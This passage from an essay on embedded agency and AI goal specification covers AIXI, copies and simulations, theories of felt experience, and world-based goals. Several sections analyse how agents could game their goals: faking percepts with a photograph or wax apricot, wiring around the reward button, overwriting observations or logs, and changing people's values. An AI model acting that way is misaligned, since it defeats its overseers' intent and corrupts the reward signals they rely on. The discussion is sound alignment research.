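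The formula also leaves part of the goal undefined, because a sensory utility function gives a value to every sequence of percepts but no score to a missing percept. Adding up rewards treats everything after death as 0, which can be better or worse than staying alive depending on the reward scale. Suppose the robot expects 90 "warm" readings and 10 "cold" ones. With scores of 1 and 0, staying alive is worth 90 and dying is worth 0. If the programmer subtracts 1 from each score, staying alive is worth −10, while dying is still worth 0. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards run from 0 to 1 and seeks it when they run from −1 to 0. Halting programs let an agent represent death, but someone still has to decide what value to give it.

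Bensinger's deeper objection is that AIXI can't learn about its own death from the deaths of others. Living people have never died either, but they see others die and know that they are similar. AIXI can simulate a human brain being crushed by an anvil, but it can't conclude that an anvil would destroy it too, because it has no hypothesis in which it is a physical thing like a brain. Its hypotheses are all computer programs, and no program can carry out AIXI's calculation, so AIXI isn't among them.

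### Attempts to put AIXI inside the world

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to let it explain its own actions by the same rules as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this variant joint AIXI. They studied it in a simple environment where each percept repeats the last action, and proved that for some sequences of actions, the total probability joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts falls to zero. However, an adversary chooses these actions in the proof, and the agent might never choose them itself.

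Joint AIXI does better if it rescales its probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. It then eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly. But the rescaling also removes the shortfall from 1 that Martin and colleagues interpret as the probability of death.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI that uses a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which can themselves consult it, and answers at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. The oracle lets an agent consider environments that contain agents like itself. But the agent still needs unlimited computing power and still receives its percepts through a given channel. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further and defined an agent as just some of the bits in the environment's memory. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this definition assumes enough to be a useful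 theory of intelligence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also reviews AIXI's failures in embedded settings, to motivate a new framework for agents that learn alongside one another.

### Which signal does the goal refer to?

Suppose the keeper's goal is to receive as many "warm" percepts as possible. Until noon, thermometer A is in the plant bed and sends its readings to register 1, which the program reads. The keeper knows that the owner will make three changes at noon:

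- The owner will move thermometer A to a shed, unplug it, and connect a new thermometer in the plant bed to register 1.
- The owner will copy the program, with all its memories, to a computer in a second greenhouse. The copy will read register 2, which has its own thermometer.
- If the keeper asks for it, a third computer will run ten simulated keepers with the same memories, whose simulated registers always read "warm".

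The keeper has enough power either to heat one place for the next 24 hours or to run the simulations. Anywhere without heat will read "cold". The table gives the number of "warm" percepts each option produces under each meaning of "my percepts".

| "My percepts" are | Heat the shed | Heat the first greenhouse | Heat the second greenhouse | Run the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the readings of thermometer A | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
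| the contents of register 1 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| the inputs of every keeper with these memories, added up | 0 | 24 | 24 | 240 |
| the inputs of one such keeper, with an equal chance of being each | 0 | 12 | 12 | 20 |

(In the last row there are two keepers, or twelve if the simulations run.)

All these signals agreed until noon, so the keeper's history fits all four meanings equally well. Later readings can settle part of the question. If the program in the first greenhouse receives "warm" while thermometer A shows "cold", it learns that A no longer supplies its percepts. But each copy will find that its own register supplies its percepts and will remember being the original keeper, so no reading can show which copy the original goal was about.

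If the designer stipulates that only register 1 counts, they would also have to say whether the goal still applies after a chip replacement or a move to another computer, because a register is an object in the world, just as a plant is. The keeper may also discover that the program copies each reading into a log before adding up the score. If the goal refers to the log, the keeper could change the log and leave the register alone.

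The input format is the same in all of these cases. Every register still holds "warm" or "cold", and "warm" still scores 1. The keeper has difficulty deciding which events in the world count as receiving "warm". Its answer depends on its ideas about registers, programs and copies, which it could later have to replace, just as it might have to replace its idea of heat.

An agent needs to identify its percepts when it has to predict how moving, copying or damaging its own parts will affect them, and a capable agent will often have to do that. A defender of sensory goals could reply that most agents never need to identify their percepts, because a simple learning program can respond to whatever is in its register without knowing what a register is. This is true as long as nothing changes the hardware in a way that matters to the program's plans.

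Copying also makes it unclear what the keeper controls. Two copies with the same program and percepts will make the same choice. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent might think it controls both copies or only one, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself.

### If experience comes first

All of this assumes that there is a physical world in which the agent has to find itself. The physicist Markus Müller, by contrast, argues in *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) that physics should begin with the question of what an observer should expect to experience next, instead of what the world is like.

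*Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), a later version, has two postulates. The first is that everything about an observer at a given moment depends on its "self state", an abstract pattern that might include its memories and what it is seeing. The second is that the chance of each possible next state depends only on the present one, and matches what an ideal method of learning from past data would predict. In the simplest version, a self state is a string of bits that grows one bit at a time, and the chance of each new bit comes from the same kind of preference for short programs that AIXI uses.

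The external world then emerges as a pattern in experience. Let $\mu$ be a computable process that could generate the bits, such as a universe with simple laws, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program for it. Müller proved that the observer's chances will converge to those of $\mu$ with a probability of at least

$$2^{-K(\mu)}$$

This lower limit is 1 in 1,024 for a 10-bit process and about 1 in a million for a 20-bit one. The program has to specify both the world's laws and the observer's place in that world. Once the probabilities have converged, the observer can act as if it lived in that world.

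On Müller's view, AIXI's rigid bridge rule becomes something like a law of nature. It makes no sense for the keeper to ask which of the twelve keepers it is, because it is the pattern that all of them share. The number of copies doesn't affect what it should expect next. A keeper with a long memory of an ordinary greenhouse should presumably expect the greenhouse to stay ordinary, even if someone runs a billion simulations.

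The view also avoids solipsism. Müller argues that if a friend's brain contains enough information about the world you share, the friend's own experience will match what you see happening to them. The two can differ in a simulation. Suppose you are running a simulated world and suddenly put a giant pink rabbit beside the house of an inhabitant called Charlie. The simulated Charlie will look astonished, but the Charlie you knew will probably go on experiencing a world without the rabbit. Switching off a simulation that receives nothing from outside wouldn't end its inhabitants' experiences.

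In ordinary situations, algorithmic idealism agrees with standard physics, provided that an algorithm can calculate the probabilities of experimental results. Only the person concerned could check its distinctive predictions, such as whether a dying patient will wake up in a simulation. The theory is also unfinished, because observers in its simplest version can never forget anything, and Müller is still looking for a version that allows forgetting. Until he finds one, the theory makes no definite prediction about death.

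If the theory is right, "my next percept" has a meaning that doesn't depend on identifying a piece of hardware, which would remove much of the difficulty about copies. But the theory wouldn't show that anyone should value percepts. Its postulates give the probabilities of self states without ranking them by value, and they don't include actions, so an agent can't use them alone to decide what to do. Müller also sets aside the question of whether an observer's next experience will contain joy or be conscious at all.

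Something can be basic in physics without being what matters. A physicalist can care only about pleasure, and someone who accepts algorithmic idealism can want a friend to recover even if they themselves never find out. Algorithmic idealism could still change what people with either goal should do. For instance, the patient might have no reason to pay a company to keep the simulation running. Müller also questions the argument that humanity should settle the galaxy to create conscious lives that would otherwise never exist, because in his theory every possible self state already exists.

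## Can felt experience be defined without mental terms?

An agent that wants to maximise pleasure minus pain has to know which things in the world are pleasures and pains. If it models the world as particles, its model contains positions and charges. If it models the world as computations, its model contains programs and their outputs. Neither has an entry for pain. The formula for felt experience adds up moment utility over time, but it assumes that someone has already supplied the moment utilities. The agent needs a rule that takes a world state $x_t$, in non-mental terms, finds every mind $i$ in it, and returns how good that mind feels:

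$$x_t\;\longmapsto\;v_i(t)\ \text{ for each mind } i$$

A bridge hypothesis isn't enough, because an agent can know exactly which register holds its percepts without knowing whether anything feels good.

People manage without such a rule because, as Wei Dai observed, their everyday model already labels people as being in pain. Similarly, a person can be selfish just by favouring the one object in their model labelled "self", but an AI that modelled only particles would first need a detailed description of itself. Like the change-collecting robot, an agent that maximises pleasure can therefore face an ontological crisis, in which its model no longer contains either "pleasure" or the person who feels it.

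A sceptic asked for a case where this causes real trouble, and the answer was the question of when a fetus becomes able to feel pain. The sceptic saw no crisis, since the ability presumably grows by degrees. That seems reasonable for a person who rarely has to decide such cases, but a utility maximiser needs a number for each of them. Wei Dai thought there might be no principled way to find one, since evolution put our everyday models together haphazardly. Another reader thought the opposite, that too many translations would fit.

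### Integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 that a system is conscious to the extent that it integrates information, meaning that the whole constrains its own past and future more than its parts do separately. A simplified version of the measure is

$$\varphi=I(X_t;X_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X^k_t;X^k_{t+1})$$

where $X_t$ is the state of the whole system, $X^k_t$ is the state of part $k$, and $I$ is how many bits one thing reveals about another. Suppose two switches start out randomly on or off. If each copies the other at every step, the state of the pair reveals 2 bits about its next state, but neither switch's state reveals anything about that same switch's next state, so $\varphi=2$. If each switch simply stays as it is, the parts account for all 2 bits and $\varphi=0$.

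The goal of maximising $\varphi$ could be stated without mental terms. But $\varphi$ measures the amount of consciousness, not how good it feels, so agony could score as high as joy. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also showed in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have more integrated information than a human brain, although it does nothing resembling thought. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Those who disagree have reason to worry that an agent maximising $\varphi$ would replace people with grids that feel nothing.

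### Functional role

Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes. Pain is the state that injury tends to produce, and that makes a creature wince and want the pain to stop. This looks circular, because "want" is also a mental word. Around 1970 the philosopher David Lewis showed how to avoid the circle by defining all the mental words together. One writes down how the states cause one another and replaces each mental word with a variable:

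$$\exists x\,\exists y:\ \text{injury}\to x,\quad x\to\text{wincing},\quad x\to y,\quad y\to\text{movements that tend to end } x$$

The arrows mean "causes". Pain is whatever fills the place of $x$, and wanting it to stop is whatever fills the place of $y$. A real definition would need a far longer list of causes and effects, but it would use ordinary words only for injuries and movements.

An agent that defined pleasure and pain by their functional roles would produce as many states as possible that fill the role of pleasure, and as few as possible that fill the role of pain, whether in neurons or silicon. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China reproducing the workings of a brain for an hour, with each person using a radio to act as one neuron. Under the functional definition, if the brain they copied was in pain, the nation as a whole would be in pain too, in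 addition to anything its citizens felt. Many people find this absurd. Functionalists can reply that a lump of neurons doesn't look as if it should feel anything either.

### Which computations are running?

Perhaps pleasure is the running of certain programs. The agent then needs to know when a physical object runs a program. On the simplest account, an object does so whenever its states can be paired, in order, with the program's states. But a clock also goes through a long series of states, so someone could pair each tick with a step of a mind enjoying a meal. Under a different pairing, the same clock would be running a mind in agony. Philosophers call this a triviality argument. If the simplest account were correct, every clock would already contain every pleasure, and the agent would have nothing to do.

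Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021), a theory of how an agent can reason about a universe that contains it, uses a stricter test. ("Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent's beliefs are sets of probability distributions instead of a single one.) The agent has beliefs about physical facts and about the outputs of programs, including outputs it hasn't worked out yet. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical facts would have been different had the program's output been different. A calculator showing 56 passes this test for 7 × 8. The clock fails it for the mind enjoying a meal, because the clock's hands would move the same way whatever the mind did next.

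The agent's utility depends on which programs run and what they output. As with sensory goals, the advantage is that a new theory of physics changes the agent's beliefs about which programs are running, but not the list of programs. Someone would still have to say which programs feel good.

The original version also required that running an extra program never make an outcome worse, an odd restriction that Kosoy called monotonicity. The agent could value a program that computes a joyful life at 10 and one that computes a life of torture at 0, but it could not value the second at −10. So it could never prefer an empty universe to one that contained only torture. Researchers have since worked on versions without this restriction.

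### What makes an experience good?

Even with a perfect test for consciousness, the agent would need a theory of valence to determine which experiences to produce. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels.

One such theory is valence structuralism, a premise of Qualia Computing's *The Universal Plot*. It holds that valence depends on the structure of an experience, meaning the properties of a mathematical object that mirrors it. Some supporters suspect the relevant property is symmetry. If so, the agent should make experiences as symmetrical as possible.

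Nobody knows how to calculate this object for a real brain. If the agent used regular brain activity as a stand-in, it might cause epileptic seizures, in which huge numbers of neurons fire in rhythm and the person often loses consciousness. A structuralist can fairly reply that the symmetry must be in the experience, and that an unconscious person has no experience. But the agent would then need a separate test for consciousness before it could use the theory.

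### Qualia Optimization

In *Qualia Optimization*, the computer scientist Thomas (2025) tried to write a formula for the goal of improving the qualia of learning machines. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the painfulness of pain. Thomas assumed for the sake of argument that AI agents have qualia and that these need improving. The goal is the designer's, but an agent that wanted to maximise its own pleasure would need the same kind of formula.

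At each step, the agent receives a perception $P_t$, updates its memory $M_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. Thomas gives this arrangement two scores. The first, $p$, measures how well the agent does its job, and the second, $q$, measures how good its experiences are, based only on its perceptions, memories and actions. A designer could maximise a weighted average of the two, $\lambda q+(1-\lambda)p$, or maximise $p$ while keeping $q$ above some minimum.

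To give $q$ some content, Thomas assumed that if a process in a machine works like the process behind a human experience, the machine has a similar experience. Functionalism alone doesn't imply this, since a state could have the right causes and effects without feeling like anything. Thomas then considered three more specific assumptions.

Suppose the quality $q$ of an agent's experience in an episode is the total reward it receives, with each successive reward discounted by a further factor of $\gamma$. A designer can add a bonus $c$ to every reward and have the agent subtract the bonus before using the reward. The agent behaves as before, but with a suitable final bonus, $q$ rises by $c/(1-\gamma)$ in every episode. With $c=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the increase is 10 points per episode.

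The bits 10100100 stand for 164 if we read them as an ordinary binary number, −36 if we treat the first bit as a minus sign, and 37 if we read them from right to left. If $q$ depends on the number, the machine's happiness depends on how an onlooker reads its memory, even if nothing in the machine changes. Thomas calls a measure like this "representation exploitable". Anyone who insists that one reading is the true one has to explain what makes it true.

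**Prediction error.** The second possibility is that an agent feels good when things go better than it expected:

$$\delta_t=R_t+\gamma\,v(P_t)-v(P_{t-1})$$

$R_t$ is the reward, and $v$ is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come. Thomas took this idea from the brain chemical dopamine, which seems to signal prediction errors in primates and has a reputation for making people feel good. But newer research links dopamine more to wanting than to liking. Addicts can crave a drug they no longer enjoy. In one small brain region, opioids doubled animals' signs of liking a sweet taste, while dopamine made them want to eat more without making them like the taste more.

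The formula also has strange consequences. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, lowering all the agent's estimates by 10 raises every error by 1, so an agent that always expected too little reward would count as happier. An agent that correctly predicted a lifetime of maximum reward would also score zero.

**Reinforcement.** Thomas's third proposal looks at what learning does to behaviour. If $\pi$ is the probability of the action the agent has just taken, the score for that step is

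$$L_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{after learning}}}{\pi_{\text{before learning}}}$$

An action whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3 scores 1.5. This ratio doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the machine's bits. But an agent that keeps gaining and losing the same habit scores higher than one whose habits stay the same. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 9 and going back scores 0.11, for an average of about 4.6, while an agent with unchanged habits scores 1. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios would fix this. Addiction is also a problem, because a drug can strengthen a habit without giving pleasure. Thomas also found that reinforcement has no clear definition for agents whose memories mix habits with beliefs about their current situation.

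Some other measures, such as the entropy of the agent's perceptions (how unpredictable they are), don't change when the perceptions are relabeled. Such measures therefore can't be used to distinguish pleasure from pain by their labels. For example, a life with 90% pleasant perceptions and 10% painful ones has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and so does a life with the proportions reversed.

The designer can also cheat by choosing what counts as the agent. Thomas first allowed an interface between the agent and the world, which could change what the agent perceived. A designer could hide a second agent inside the interface to do the job, and give the official agent a blissful simulated world. $q$ would then be at its maximum, but it would not include the hidden agent's experiences. Thomas closed this loophole by removing the interface.

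If machines have no qualia, raising $q$ only changes a number. If they do have qualia but the chosen assumption is wrong, a high $q$ could accompany terrible suffering, and an agent with no other measure of feeling couldn't discover the mistake. In a later talk, Thomas still had no satisfying formula or guess about what might feel good to an agent, although some directions looked more promising than others.

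### More than a reward signal

Training a system with rewards may not give it any experience of them. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a 2026 talk, proposes conditions that a state must meet to be a valenced experience:

- It picks out something that is happening or that the system imagines, such as an action, a situation or an object.
- It motivates an action that amounts to judging that thing good or bad, such as continuing to eat an ice cream or stepping off a sharp stone. It may do so by changing what the system learns.
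- It probably feeds into further thought instead of causing the action directly. (Butlin marks this condition with a question mark.)
- It is conscious.

Someone who turns left at a junction purely out of conditioning has not judged the junction to be good or bad, so the state that caused the turn fails the second condition.

Butlin applies these conditions to several AI systems. In a simple neural network, the reward arrives after the network has processed its input and only adjusts the network's connections. It can't affect that processing, so the network doesn't evaluate the input in the relevant sense. This argument doesn't exclude a network that receives its past rewards as part of its input, which can relate them to its earlier inputs and actions. In the Go-playing program AlphaGo, one network evaluates possible future positions and so influences which move the program makes. This looks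 more like a valenced experience, and it happens during play, without rewards or learning. Networks that directly output the value of each available action are less promising candidates, because their outputs resemble motivation more than feeling.

These verdicts count against using reward as a measure of pleasure, but Butlin's list isn't a definition free of mental terms, because it includes "conscious". If an agent dropped that condition and maximised whatever met the other three, it might fill warehouses with computers evaluating winning Go positions.

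Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, found possible signs of valence inside language models. They trained models in a maze with rewards and punishments, and extracted patterns of internal activity that represented success and failure. Adding the punishment pattern during unrelated tasks made the models express negative emotions and refuse requests, while adding the reward pattern had the opposite effect. The patterns were present before the maze training. This is evidence that the models have a general representation of things going well or badly, which broadly affects their behavior. It doesn't show that the models feel anything, and a model could also use such a representation to portray a character's feelings.

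### Belief in place of feeling

A 2018 preprint avoids the problem of valence by defining happiness as the belief that one's goals are being met. Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, starts with an agent $a$ that is just a physical structure. An observer estimates the probability that the agent has utility function $u$ by looking at how well suited the structure is to maximising $u$. The agent's hedonic welfare is then

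$$H=\sum_u P(u\mid a)\,E[u(h)\mid a]$$

Here $h$ is the actual history of the world, and $E[u(h)\mid a]$ is how well that history can be expected to satisfy $u$, given only the agent's physical make-up. The idea is that a brain shaped by many gloomy reports usually exists in a gloomy world.

Oesterheld's example is Anna, who cares mainly about the environment and has learned a lot about its decline. Suppose her goal is to protect the environment with 90% probability and to be rich with 10% probability. Her brain indicates scores of 2 and 8 on these goals, so her hedonic welfare is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6. If what she learned were wrong and the environment really scored 7, her preference satisfaction would be 7.1, but her hedonic welfare would still be 2.6.

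No mental term appears in the formula. However, $E[u(h)\mid a]$ is what an ideal observer could infer from Anna's body, which may differ from what Anna believes. An undiagnosed tumour would lower her score before she felt ill or suspected anything. Oesterheld acknowledges this problem with the example of Bob, who knows facts implying a 0.01% chance that he will die in a car crash in the next year, but believes the chance is 0.0001%. The formula rates him as less happy than he is. It also gives old beliefs as much weight as new ones, although people seem to be happiest about winning the lottery when they have just heard the news. Oesterheld suggests looking at the algorithm an agent implements instead of its whole body, and giving more weight to recent changes in belief or to whatever the agent is currently thinking about. The first suggestion requires a way to tell which algorithm an agent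 is running, and comparing beliefs over time requires a way to tell when two agents are the same person.

More importantly, a belief isn't a feeling. Someone with a toothache can sincerely think that life is going well. We could add "avoid pain" to the person's goals, but then the formula would need a definition of pain. Oesterheld acknowledges that hedonists usually mean raw pleasure, and that equating happiness with this kind of belief probably doesn't fully capture what they mean.

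### Pointing to feelings

Perhaps nobody needs a definition, because we can refer to a feeling by having it. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew it was H₂O. They could point to a sample and mean "whatever this is". Someone with a headache can likewise use "pain" to mean "whatever this is", and leave it to scientists to find out what pains have in common.

This explains how people can talk about pain without a theory, and it may be how they learned the word. But the samples all come from creatures much like us, and in these creatures many properties go together. The candidate definitions agree about a happy person and disagree about almost everything else:

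| | Much integrated information | Right functional role | Living neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happy person | yes | yes | yes |
| An ordinary computer simulating that person's brain | almost none | yes | no |
| A huge grid of logic gates | yes | no | no |

More samples from people wouldn't help to choose between these theories. The computer might report that it was happy, but it would do so whichever theory were true, because it reproduces what the person would say. An artificial agent with no feelings would have no samples of its own, so it would have to start from ours.

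A reader of Wei Dai's essay suggested a different shortcut. The physical world produces a person's everyday model of it, and the person's values apply to that model. Combining the two steps gives a rule that maps the physical world directly to a value, so our values have referred to physics all along. This is true, but the rule includes every mistake in the model. If a person can't see that an animal is in pain, the rule gives that pain no weight.

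### Is pain any worse off than "chair"?

Perhaps pain is another everyday concept with blurred edges, like that of a chair. No one can define a chair in terms of particles either, yet people can still recognize one. Pain would then be no better or worse a goal than diamonds or warm plants.

Once we know everything about a tree stump's shape and use, whether to call it a chair is a matter of convenience. But many people think that whether a lobster in boiling water is in pain is a further question of fact, which we could get wrong however we chose to use the word "pain".

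A vague definition of pleasure matters more for a maximiser than for a shopper, because a small error in a borderline case could determine nearly everything the maximiser does. Suppose its definition counts a grid of logic gates as having a thousandth of a person's pleasure, and the grid takes a millionth of the resources to run. Grids then produce a thousand times more of what the definition counts as pleasure for the same resources, so the agent will build grids instead of helping people.

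### If nothing fits the ordinary notion

Illusionists, such as the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish, think the search for felt qualities fails because there aren't any. Injury causes brain states that make us groan and seek help. In their view, when we look inward, the brain misrepresents these states as having an extra, indescribable quality. If so, that would explain why no physical definition seems to capture it.

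If illusionism is true, an agent that took the ordinary notion of felt experience literally would have nothing to maximise, because every outcome would score zero. Even if it were 99% sure that illusionism was true, it would act entirely on the 1% chance that it was false, like the agent that wanted diamonds made of classical atoms.

Illusionists still take painkillers, so they plainly don't conclude that nothing matters. They can say that what matters is the brain state itself, with its effects on attention, desire and behaviour. The philosopher François Kammerer has argued that this view needs a defence, since pain seems bad because of how it feels. Illusionists could also value the absence of whatever people are trying to escape when they say they are in pain. Either answer would give an agent a basis for its values, but the agent would have to identify the right functional states, and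 so decide whether Block's imaginary nation could suffer.

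## Can a goal refer to the world beyond the senses?

An agent that cares about pleasure or strawberries has to identify them in a world it knows only through its inputs. Suppose we want a robot to put a strawberry on a plate, and we teach it the concept by holding up objects and telling it which ones are strawberries. The robot receives only pixels from a webcam. We use "strawberry" to mean the object that causes certain patterns of pixels, but the robot could learn that the word means the patterns themselves. It could then achieve its goal by holding a photograph of a strawberry on a plate in front of the webcam.

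The example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI alignment. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* treats it as an open problem. Solving even a toy version would require building a machine that has a causal model of its surroundings and can form concepts at any level of that model, including raw pixels. The machine must also be able to fool its own senses and still pursue only the real thing.

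### Why matching examples don't help

Arbital's *Environmental goals* formalizes the problem using the example of an apricot on a plate. The variables $E_1,\dots,E_n$ describe the environment, and $E_1$ is 1 if there is an apricot on the plate. The agent receives a camera image $S$, which depends on the environment in a complicated way, and a reward $R$ from a person who presses a button when they see an apricot.

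During training, the designers limit the agent's actions so that the variables $E_{m+1},\dots,E_n$ stay at zero, which makes $R=E_1$. These variables could stand for a wax apricot that fools the person, or a wire that bypasses the button. After training, the agent can take more actions, and some of them produce the reward more easily than a real apricot would.

Consider two hypotheses about what the agent is meant to achieve: $G_E$, an apricot on the plate, and $G_R$, a reward of 1. They give every training example the same score, so the training data $D$ are equally probable under both:

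$$\frac{P(G_E\mid D)}{P(G_R\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid G_E)}{P(D\mid G_R)}\times\frac{P(G_E)}{P(G_R)}=\frac{P(G_E)}{P(G_R)}$$

If the agent initially assigns $G_R$ four times the probability of the alternative, perhaps because $G_R$ is simpler to describe, that ratio will be the same after a million examples on which the two agree. Only a case on which they disagree, such as a wax apricot that the trainer rejects, can change it. But that example rules out only fakes that look like wax.

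A test can make an agent look more successful than it is. If part of the camera image always matches the apricot, an agent that fetches apricots may have learned only to produce that part of the image. A fair test has to let the agent put a screen in front of the camera, so that it could produce the same image without fetching an apricot.

Designers could instead train the agent to avoid tampering. They would keep giving it new ways to fake the reward, with an extra signal $Q$ that marks each fake. They would then switch $Q$ off and see whether the agent still avoided fakes it had not seen before. Yudkowsky thinks this is worth trying, but suspects the agent might learn only to avoid its own interference. If a stranger began tampering with the button, he would have more confidence in an agent whose goal was the apricot itself.

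### Inferring first, scoring second

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes a way to give an agent such a goal, in two steps. The agent first finds the program that best explains its history $h$:

$$q_0=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ gives to the history, and the second factor favours short programs, as in AIXI. The agent then calculates utility from the hidden states $z$ that the program may have passed through:

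$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

The programmer can't know in advance what model the agent will learn, so the goal starts as a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent has to match to something in its model. A temporary utility function makes the agent explore until the model is good enough.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains a switch that keeps its setting for four steps and then gets a new one at random. The agent can observe the switch or overwrite the observation with any value, which amounts to a small delusion box. It scores 1 whenever its previous action correctly predicted the current setting. If it watches the switch, it predicts correctly on three of every four steps and half the time on the other, for an average of 3.5/4 = 0.875. If it always overwrites its observations, it can only guess at random, and averages 0.5.

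If the guess only had to match the observation, the agent could write its own guess into the observation and score 1 every time.

| The guess has to match | Watching the switch | Overwriting the observation |
|---|---|---|
| the observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| the switch | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The utility function has to take actions as well as observations as inputs. An observation of "on" shows that the switch is on if the agent hasn't tampered with its input, but gives no information about the switch if the agent wrote "on" itself. A function of observations alone would have to score the two cases equally.

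The agent keeps watching only because the switch is unpredictable. If the switch followed a fixed pattern that the agent had learned, the agent could guess correctly without looking. It would then have no reason to avoid overwriting its observations, and overwriting them would be harmless.

Defining rewards over hidden states was already standard. Sutton and Barto, in *Partial Observability*, describe problems in which the reward depends on the true state but the agent receives only observations that depend on that state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied techniques from operations research to choosing the best actions in such problems. The designer usually supplies the list of states, but Hibbard's agent has to learn the model its goal refers to.

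### When the model is wrong

A greenhouse keeper with a world-based goal can still let the plants freeze if its model is wrong. Suppose the keeper is 95% sure that a lamp aimed at the thermometer also heats the bed enough to guarantee warm plants. In fact, the lamp hardly heats the bed and gives the plants only a 0.1 chance of being warm. The keeper calculates the chance of warm plants as 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.955 with the lamp and 0.9 with the heater, so it chooses the lamp.

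However, this keeper has a reason to find the mistake. If it could first test the lamp with a thermometer in the soil, it would use the heater whenever the lamp failed, and its expected utility would rise to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995. A keeper that only wanted the display to read "warm" would gain nothing from the test.

A mistake in matching the goal to the model is harder to correct. If the description matches nothing, Hibbard's agent fails or keeps looking. But the description may also match several things. Suppose the keeper's model has one variable for the temperature of the bed and another for the temperature of the thermometer's probe, and the two have always agreed. If the keeper matches "the temperature of the plants" to the probe, it will use the lamp and won't notice the mistake, because all its predictions will be correct. This is the apricot problem again. Hibbard relies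 on designers knowing enough about the environment to write descriptions that match only the right thing.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, still recommends model-based utility functions to avoid self-delusion, but notes that if the agent's utility depends on what people value, the agent could raise it by changing the people. Hibbard's solution is to judge outcomes at one time by the values of people at another. For example, if next year's greenhouse is judged by the values people hold this year, the agent gains nothing by persuading everyone to like dead plants.

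### Writing a world-based goal as a score for histories

Hibbard's $u(h)$ takes only the agent's actions and observations as input, yet it makes the agent care about a switch. It is an instance of the score $E[W\mid h]$ from the discussion of the argument from access, and this score leads to the same choices as the world-based function $W$.

For example, if the keeper chooses the heater, the display shows the true temperature, but if the keeper chooses the lamp, the plants have a 0.1 chance of being warm regardless of what the display reads.

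| History | Probability, given the plan | Score for the percept alone | Expected warmth, given the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| heater, then "warm" | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| heater, then "cold" | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| lamp, then "warm" | 0.99 | 1 | 0.1 |
| lamp, then "cold" | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 |

Scoring the percept alone favours the lamp, as before. Scoring the expected warmth gives the heater 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and the lamp 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1, the same scores as the world-based goal. A keeper can therefore care about the plants even though its utility function receives only the keeper's own history. The original sensory goal failed because it gave "warm" a score of 1 whatever had caused it.

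This assumes that $h$ is the true history and not a log that the keeper could edit.

A commenter on Bensinger's dialogue about AIXI objected to this approach, arguing that a utility function that takes only sensory input will either be wrong or be "a utility function with a second induction system hidden inside it". Induction here means learning about the world from experience. To score "warm" at only 0.1 after the lamp, the function has to use facts about lamps and thermometers.

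The objection is right about a function that the programmer writes once and never updates. Suppose the keeper learns that a magnet makes the display read "warm" but leaves the plants cold. The old scoring rule still assigns a probability of 0.95 to the plants being warm whenever a magnet is nearby and the display reads "warm". The keeper makes predictions with its new model but scores them with the old one, so it will prefer the magnet, which scores 0.95, to the heater, which scores 0.9, even though it knows that the plants will freeze.

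Hibbard's agent avoids this by using a single model for both jobs, but that model still has to contain something that corresponds to the goal. The commenter preferred to define utility over a world model from the start, and acknowledged that this leaves the hard problem of defining the utility function we want. Someone who replied couldn't see how to write a function that would assign sensible utilities to the states of an arbitrary program. Rewriting $W$ as a score for histories doesn't make that easier, because someone has to specify $W$ first.

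### Values about things nobody senses

The warmth of the plants is a latent variable for the keeper, something it never senses directly but infers as a cause of its percepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are mostly about latent variables. Our eyes respond to light, but we care about trees, cars and other people. We also care about how these things really are, not just about our estimates of them. For example, someone can want a person who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even if they never find out whether that person is.

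An agent that values things beyond its senses doesn't have to calculate its total utility, only how its actions would change it. So it can value the happiness of strangers it will never affect or even think about. But nobody could discover this part of its values from its choices.

That makes it hard for anyone else to learn what a person values. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. If the pictures don't show it, the person may rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. If they include news reports of mass graves, the person will rank it low, and the AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. The AI could ask the person to rank its actions instead, but the person would have to predict what those actions would do.

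Some latent variables also correspond to nothing in the world. A person who values the happiness of ghosts wants actual ghosts to be happy, but ghosts probably don't exist. An AI trying to help could use the person's own model, but it would repeat the person's mistakes. If it uses a better model, the variables the person cares about may be missing. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, the problem of finding what in the world, if anything, the variables in someone's model refer to.

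Wentworth thinks that at least some human concepts point to something real. Anyone who examines one tree learns something about other trees, and so would an alien with a completely different theory of the world. The concept of a tree is therefore useful for prediction in more than one ontology.

### Concepts that survive translation

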